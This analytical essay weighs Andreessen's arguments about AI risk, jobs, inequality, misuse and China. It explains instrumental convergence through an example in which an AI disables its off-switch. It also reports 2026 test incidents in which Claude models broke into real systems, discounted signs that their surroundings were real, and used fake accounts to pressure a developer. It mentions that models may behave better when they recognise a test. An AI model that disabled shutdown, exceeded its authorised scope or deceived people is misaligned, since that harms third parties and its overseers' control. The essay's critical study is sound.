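A system is goal-directed, in this sense, if it selects actions by their expected results and changes course when it meets an obstacle. The simplest model of such a system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

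Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* after that action and U(s) is the score the system gives to the outcome. Nothing in the formula requires life or consciousness. Andreessen may well be right that AI has no desires it can feel, but the safety argument needs only goal-directed behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows how such behaviour could become dangerous. A machine scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first, so its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone. If it disables the switch, its expected score rises to 0.99. It will therefore disable the switch, even though it neither fears death nor dislikes its operators. The same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring money, are useful for many different goals. Safety researchers call this general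 pattern instrumental convergence.

A penalty of more than 0.09 for touching the switch would reverse the machine's choice. Penalties could therefore solve the problem in principle, but designers would have to think of every harmful shortcut and check that training had instilled the penalties. Researchers would need experiments to find out how closely real models resemble this machine, though a model that drafts one email and stops doesn't resemble it much.

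In his notes on the essay, Jacobs objects that Andreessen calls the AI tutor in the opening pages "infinitely compassionate" but describes AI as mere code when he discusses whether it could kill people. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. He also predicts that Andreessen would say the chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his spouse was only processing text and had no emotions. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes the tutor's behaviour, which needs no inner feeling. That reading is reasonable, but it also means that an AI's lack of feeling wouldn't prevent it from behaving with hostility.

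### Paperclips and stupidity

Thompson also raised the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts all available matter into them, including people. Andreessen replied that the story contains a logical fallacy because it requires a machine brilliant enough to defeat every security measure, make its own chips and manipulate its owners, yet so stupid that it cares about nothing except paperclips. He said believers explain this away by invoking "orthogonality", the claim that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently.

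Thompson asked whether Andreessen was making an orthogonality argument himself, since he expects AI to become more intelligent than people without acquiring any will or drive. Andreessen responded by comparing orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, which doesn't answer the objection. If intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, it doesn't bring good ones, and a model could pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce. If great intelligence does bring sensible goals, then AI can have goals, and Andreessen is wrong to call that idea a category error.

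Andreessen had a better argument from evidence. He told Thompson that believers in the paperclip story say the machine will be incapable of moral reasoning, but that anyone can already have a moral argument with a language model, and the models are good at it. This counts against the idea that the machine couldn't understand why people object to becoming paperclips, but it doesn't show that the understanding will govern what the machine does. An embezzler can understand accounting law and still break it. Orthogonality is only the claim that a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is possible, and it gives no reason to think that companies are likely to build one.

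In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, Christoph Janz uses the paperclip example to explain why researchers worry. Janz invests in AI startups, as Andreessen does, and agrees completely with Andreessen's essay about the benefits. He says he would love to hear a compelling counterargument about the risk, but he found the essay full of ad hominem attacks. He jokingly nominates its "not alive" sentence for a prize for the most questionable assumptions in the fewest words. The joke is fair, though Janz does not name the assumptions. He also calls that sentence the only thing Andreessen says about the issue, which overlooks the passage on evolution. The interview with Thompson came closer to the counterargument Janz wanted.

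### Harm that nobody intends

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked the unstated fifth step in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", a reply he published in June 2023. He shared Andreessen's view that people exaggerate the danger from misinformation and inequality, and that careless regulation could do more harm than good. On the loss of control over AI, however, he accused Andreessen of offering aphorisms in place of arguments. The people who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down, he pointed out, and virologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. (Whether the pandemic began in a laboratory remains disputed. Chernobyl is enough for the point.)

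The 1954 test of the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo is another case, and it bears on Andreessen's remark that anyone can learn the mathematics of AI from a textbook. The bomb's designers understood its physics better than almost anyone alive. They expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

Such accidents refute the idea that a machine must want to kill before it can kill on a large scale. They don't show that a machine without goals could cause extinction, because a reactor doesn't try to get around the people shutting it down. The fear of extinction still depends on goal-directed AI. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, has long used a comparison between people and ants to explain how a goal could lead to killing without malice. Builders who destroy an anthill have nothing against ants, but the anthill is in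 the way of their goal. In *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris (2023) discussed evolution and the alignment problem with Andreessen. Andreessen's point about evolution does not answer the ant comparison, because the comparison doesn't depend on malice or instincts for combat. It does assume that people will have as little control over the machine as ants have over builders.

### The demand for a test

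Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what result would refute it, and how we could tell when a danger zone is near. He says believers mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This complaint was strong in 2023. The one-sentence statement on extinction contained no prediction checkable within a year. Andreessen told Thompson that he had looked for testable claims in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he regards as the movement's founding text, and found extrapolations covering billions of years. "You can't prove it won't happen" is a bad argument because it works equally well for any imaginable disaster.

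But Andreessen's position is no more testable. If killer AI is a category error, no observation could support it. When Thompson asked for the testable hypothesis behind his own view, Andreessen pointed out that existing systems were not seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of Earth. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested an AI that built its own chip plants, or one that hired a hitman to kill him and left a money trail. These are sensible answers from somebody who considers killer AI possible but unlikely. Both events would also be very late warnings. Thompson suggested that people could then pull the plug, but much of the dispute is about whether they could.

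Researchers can test more of the fear if they divide it into smaller claims:

| Claim | Can anyone test it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Models can complete long tasks without help | Yes, by setting them tasks |
| Models will take harmful or forbidden actions to finish a task | Yes, by counting such actions in trial runs |
| Models behave better when they recognise a test | In part, because the comparison needs a test they do not recognise |
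| People could not regain control of a far more capable model | Only by extrapolating from weaker models |
| Losing control would lead to extinction | No |

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of outcomes they cannot test. For a nuclear reactor, safety analysts measure how often pumps and valves fail, then calculate the chance that enough of them fail together to cause a meltdown. This method works when analysts can list the main ways a plant can fail, and nobody can yet do that for advanced AI. So any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, including zero, is a judgement.

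Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He argues that the precautionary principle, applied to fire, the wheel or microchips, would have left people much poorer. This is a strong objection to a rule that forbids anything not proven safe. Under a more moderate rule, a precaution is justified if p × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm it would prevent, L is the size of that harm, and C is the harm the precaution itself would do. Andreessen would insist that C include lost medicines and growth, and it should. But if L is as large as human extinction, he needs p to be extremely small, and only his claim of a category error would establish that without further argument. He also told Thompson that he favours humility and taking one step at a time, which is hard to reconcile with certainty that the risk does not exist.

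Andreessen described the engineer's alternative to speculation, which is to build the technology, test it, find the risks, and work out how to contain them. AI companies have been doing roughly this, and in 2026 some of the containment failed during the tests.

### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

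Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examines all four incidents. The testers asked the models to attack simulated targets, and the models ran without the security safeguards Anthropic builds into its public releases. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository.

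A defender of Andreessen could call this human error, because people told a program to break into computers and then connected it to the wrong ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly supports that reading, since it blames a failure of operational security. But it also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it, and recklessly carried on with the task, which a misdirected tool such as a drill cannot do.

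The incidents are therefore good evidence against the claim that "AI doesn't have goals", if that claim is about behaviour. The models pursued an objective in unfamiliar surroundings and harmed people their developers would have wanted them to spare. The incidents are not evidence that Claude felt any desire. The testers set the objective, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It also did not report that the models were seeking power or trying to survive. A wider search, which began with about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Most of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, though it agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts and staff.

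The finding about concealment does not cover a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge with its safeguards off, and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

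Deceiving a stranger comes closer to the "incredibly devious things" that Andreessen said would change his mind, although he was imagining an AI that had chosen its own goals. It is still very far from causing extinction, which would require a model able to act against everyone who tried to stop it. These incidents do not show that any model has such abilities. The 9 runs do provide the kind of measurement he asked for in 2023, a rate that developers can try to lower and critics can check.

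Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is improved training. The other is that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested, which would make the lower rate of bad behaviour weaker evidence of how they would act outside a test.

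## Harmful speech, jobs, inequality and misuse

A chatbot can spread lies, and an employer can replace staff with software, whether or not AI has goals of its own. Andreessen's claim of a category error therefore does not apply to the other feared harms, and he needs a separate argument about each.

### Harmful speech

Andreessen argues that restricting AI-generated hate speech and misinformation would be worse than allowing them. He grants that every country makes some content illegal, and that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a framework exists for restricting even terrible content, he says, government agencies and activist groups will demand ever more censorship. He says the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He draws this lesson from a decade of disputes over social media, which he watched from Facebook's board.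 He thinks the stakes are higher now because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

A slippery slope has several steps, and each of them can fail. Suppose five steps lead from banning incitement to banning ordinary political opinions, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance that all five happen is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That would be a serious risk, but "inevitability" requires every step to be certain. Andreessen himself mentions exceptions, linking to Twitter and Substack. Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, points out that Twitter reversed many of its moderation decisions under Elon Musk, so restrictions can shrink as well as grow. Gordon adds that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

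Jacobs answers with the legal maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. Otherwise, he says, there could be no laws at all. Andreessen accepts a ban on child pornography, so he must think a society can stop somewhere on the slippery slope.

A more modest version of his argument still holds despite this objection. If a few companies' chatbots answer most of the world's questions, one badly chosen rule about what they may say affects everyone at once. That is a good reason to want competing models and published rules, whether or not the slippery slope is inevitable.

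Andreessen also claims that people worried about social harms took over the AI-risk movement, and that its name changed from "AI safety" to "AI alignment" as a result. The history of the term doesn't support him. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Its subject was machines far more capable than people, not offensive language. AI companies later began to use the word for their work on chatbots too. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" to describe training its models to follow instructions, and measured how often they produced toxic text. Andreessen is right that the term broadened, but he mistook the newer meaning for the original one.

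The mistake matters because it lets Andreessen treat the people who fear extinction and the people who want speech codes as one group. Jacobs replies that they are mostly different people, and that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". He is right about the campaigners, but the two concerns overlap more at the companies. OpenAI blocks hateful and violent answers from ChatGPT, and its chief executive signed the statement on extinction. Jacobs also complains that Andreessen set out to discuss whether AI will damage society but discussed only the people who say it will, which is harder to answer.

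### Why Andreessen expects more jobs

Andreessen's argument about jobs is much better, and even Jacobs welcomes it as an attempt to address the question. The core mistake of people who fear automation, Andreessen says, is the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work to be shared out. Against it he sets a chain of causes:

1. Technology lets firms produce more with less.
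2. Competition turns the savings into lower prices.
3. Customers have money left over and spend it on other things.
4. The new demand creates new products and industries, which hire the people whom machines replaced.
5. Wages rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them.

History so far supports Andreessen. He recalls the fear of outsourcing in the 2000s and of automation in the 2010s, and observes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Jacobs objects that technology plainly does destroy jobs, since few people still tend looms. Andreessen means that it makes other jobs possible, and Jacobs asks whether those will be as satisfying. Andreessen's chain of reasoning also doesn't cover how long new jobs take to replace the old ones or whether the same people get them.

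Andreessen then addresses the hardest case, in which AI replaces all existing human labour. He predicts that productivity would soar, prices would fall almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would employ "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the new demand. He argues that the cycle would repeat if AI took over that work too.

The weak point is the assumption that entrepreneurs would still want to hire people. Past machines did some tasks and left others to humans, so new demand meant new work for them. Suppose instead that AI can do any task as well as a person for $2 an hour. A bookkeeper who earned $30 an hour can now charge no more than $2, because a firm can get the same work from AI at that price. If demand for bookkeeping grows tenfold, firms will buy ten times as much of it, still at $2. Her wage therefore collapses even though the example doesn't assume a fixed lump of labour.

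This result assumes that firms can always buy more AI at $2 an hour, which they can't do if chips or electricity are scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $40 in drug research or do the bookkeeping that takes a person two hours. A firm that uses it for bookkeeping gives up that $40, so it would rather pay a human bookkeeper anything up to $20 an hour. She keeps her job even though the computer is better than she is at both bookkeeping and research, which economists explain by comparative advantage. This protects her wage only while computing stays scarce. If suppliers build enough capacity to bring the price down to $2 an hour, the most a firm will pay her is $1 an hour.

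Scarce computing power is a realistic assumption for now, and Andreessen discusses a coming shortage in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). Some customers will also pay extra for a human teacher or musician, which would keep those wages above the cap. But the essay makes neither argument.

In October 2025 Fortune reported another reply from Andreessen, that even if AI did destroy jobs and make everyone poor, prices would drop. A low wage is no hardship if everything is cheap enough, so the outcome depends on which prices fall. Say the bookkeeper used to earn $30 an hour and spend half of it on rent and half on other things. If all prices fall by 95%, her old way of life costs $1.50 for each hour she works, and she is better off on $2. If rent stays the same and only other prices fall, the same life costs $15.75, and she is destitute. AI cannot create land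 in a convenient place, and Andreessen himself names housing as a sector that resists new technology.

Andreessen came closer to acknowledging the problem in a podcast a month after the essay. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor* (Shin, 2023) reports him saying that US growth could reach 100% a year in an ideal case, where AI can do anything humans can and the whole population shares the benefits. People would normally get their share through wages. If nobody needs human labour, they would need to get it some other way, and his programme doesn't propose one.

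### What has happened to jobs

The best American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP's records on millions of workers, up to June 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to compare occupations whose tasks AI can readily do with less exposed ones, separately for each age group. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

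The 19% is measured relative to the less exposed group. If employment in that group had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have fallen about 11%, from 100 to 89. The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, which is evidence that it isn't temporary. Fortune (2026) reports that critics still dispute the cause, though the researchers found the original decline even after controlling for other economic shocks.

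French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post dated 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Their study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet contract terminations also fell, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. An employer's headcount can therefore hold steady while graduates find it harder to get hired.

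Canada is a useful check on both studies. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown that affects new workers first could produce that pattern without AI, but it would not by itself explain the American and French gaps between exposed and unexposed jobs.

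Andreessen is right so far that AI has not caused mass unemployment. The evidence gives less support to his stronger claim that the fear has no basis at all. These studies also provide little evidence about his hardest case, in which AI replaces all human labour, because that has not happened as of 2026.

### Andreessen on jobs in 2026

Andreessen has become more emphatic about jobs. In January 2026 he called the panic about them "totally off base", according to *Marc Andreessen* (Lenny's Newsletter), and argued that AI is arriving just in time to offset shrinking populations. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him in March calling the idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect". He said large companies had overhired after the pandemic, that many were overstaffed by half or more, and that AI gave them a "silver bullet excuse" for job cuts.

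Overhiring is a plausible cause of some layoffs. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, and Jack Dorsey, who cut 40% of the staff at the payments company Block, conceded that overhiring played a part there. Overhiring explains the Stanford findings less well, because the decline among young workers also appears in customer service, which a boom in hiring programmers would not explain. Andreessen also argued that AI could not have caused the layoffs because, until December 2025, it "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs. That argument applies only to past layoffs and leaves open what happens once AI is good enough.

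By November Andreessen, who now helps to lead a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, had a different argument. He told its conference in San Francisco that "both utopians and the doomers" would be disappointed by the size of the economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). He said that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", which limits both job losses and growth. But the barriers do not prevent all change, since the head of a large health system told the same conference that AI tools were saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

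The essay made the boom conditional on AI spreading freely, so Andreessen hasn't contradicted his forecast. But his reason for saying jobs are safe has changed since 2023, when he argued that AI would spread and create demand. In November 2026 his argument was partly that regulation would stop AI from spreading. He wants to remove that regulation, and if he succeeded, only the 2023 argument would be left to reassure workers.

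### Inequality

One worry is that if AI did take the jobs, its owners would collect all the rewards. Andreessen calls this a Marxist fallacy. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many customers as possible, so competition drives prices down until everybody has it. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models. He adds that some of the best AI was free for anyone to use in 2023.

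The essay links to a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers. This strongly supports the claim that customers gain most from new technology.

It is weaker support for the claim that wealth won't concentrate, because people can use a product without owning a share of its profits. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year and innovators kept 2.2%, they would receive $220 billion. Divided among 100,000 owners, that would be $2.2 million each. The remaining $9.78 trillion, divided among 8 billion people, would be about $1,200 each. Everyone would gain and customers would capture almost all the value, but the gap between owners and customers would grow enormously. Andreessen's own example fits this pattern,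 since he notes that selling affordable cars made Musk the richest man in the world.

Nordhaus also studied a period in which most people earned their living from work. His 2.2% figure measures how innovators and customers divided the gains, but it doesn't cover what happens when income moves from workers to the owners of machines, where people without wages could be unable to pay the rent even if they can use a chatbot for free.

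Andreessen instead blames inequality on the sectors that resist technology, namely housing, education and health care. High prices in those sectors hurt poorer households most, and cheaper AI tutoring or medical advice would help them. This is a good argument for letting AI into those sectors, but it does not show that AI's effects elsewhere will be distributed equally.

### Misuse

Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He rejects a ban because AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn, and stopping its spread would take a totalitarian world government. Instead, he proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

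Andreessen writes that he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is not already illegal. Fake nude images were a counterexample at the time. Some American states had banned them, but no federal criminal law clearly covered a fake nude of an adult. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act is consistent with Andreessen's recommendation that if somebody identifies a new bad use, "we ban that use".

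A European ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's position. It targets the tool as well as the person who misuses it. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever", but the EU's exemption for open-source AI does not cover prohibited practices. If an app exists only to undress people in photographs, banning the app is a sensible way to ban that use.

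The two laws are also a small test of his slippery-slope argument. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, and civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe. That is a real drawback of a narrow rule and a reason to watch how platforms apply it, but it is still far from Orwell's *1984*.

Criminal law has two further limits. Punishment comes after the crime, which is too late to prevent the harm if someone causes a pandemic. American law against hacking also generally requires intent. When Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, the people running the tests had not intended them to, and the models themselves cannot be prosecuted.

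Andreessen's proposal to use AI for defence got a good test in October 2026. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Defenders had found the flaws first, as he hoped. But word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would use AI. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

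This is a success, but finding a flaw protects nobody until each website installs the fix, and news of the fix also helps attackers. Software can be repaired in days, whereas a new virus could spread for months before people had a vaccine, so an advantage for defence in one field may not carry over to another. Jacobs asks who will do this defensive work, given how much Andreessen distrusts government. In the essay, Andreessen assigns it to governments working with companies. It is unclear why officials he trusts to hunt terrorists with AI could not also inspect a dangerous model.

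### China

Andreessen thinks the most serious danger is that China wins global dominance in AI. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control, "full stop", and intends to spread it through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. In the July 2023 podcast he warned that China would help other rulers build a "perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state". He answers with "We win, they lose", Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War.

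Part of this is well founded. China does use AI for surveillance, and Andreessen links to reporting on it and to a translation of China's national AI plan, which is more documentation than he offers for most of his claims. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, described Chinese dominance of AI technology as a major concern on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. But "full stop" is wrong. The notes to The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* list everyday uses of AI in China and robots to relieve its labour shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says there that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI.

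Andreessen's alarm about China does not meet the standard of evidence he set for people who fear killer AI. He doesn't say what share of the world's AI would count as dominance, or what China would have to do or not do to prove him wrong. Parts of his fear could be turned into testable claims, for example by counting the governments that buy Chinese surveillance systems. Parts of the fear of losing control of AI, which he dismissed, could be made testable too.

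Andreessen's test of motives is also awkward for him. The host of a Brookings podcast (2026) observes that the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race with China to justify limiting regulation of AI companies. Investors in those companies, including Andreessen, profit from limited regulation.

His remedy also doesn't follow from the danger. In a clip on the same podcast, the US Treasury secretary says that China is "trailing substantially". If so, the United States has some room to test its models carefully without losing the lead. A model that its developers can't control would also be a poor weapon.

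Andreessen's warning about Chinese dominance also conflicts with what he says about misuse, where he describes AI as "like air", impossible to contain because anybody can learn to build it. If that were true, no country could dominate it. Dominance is possible only because the most capable AI needs scarce chips and large data centres, which governments can find and regulate.
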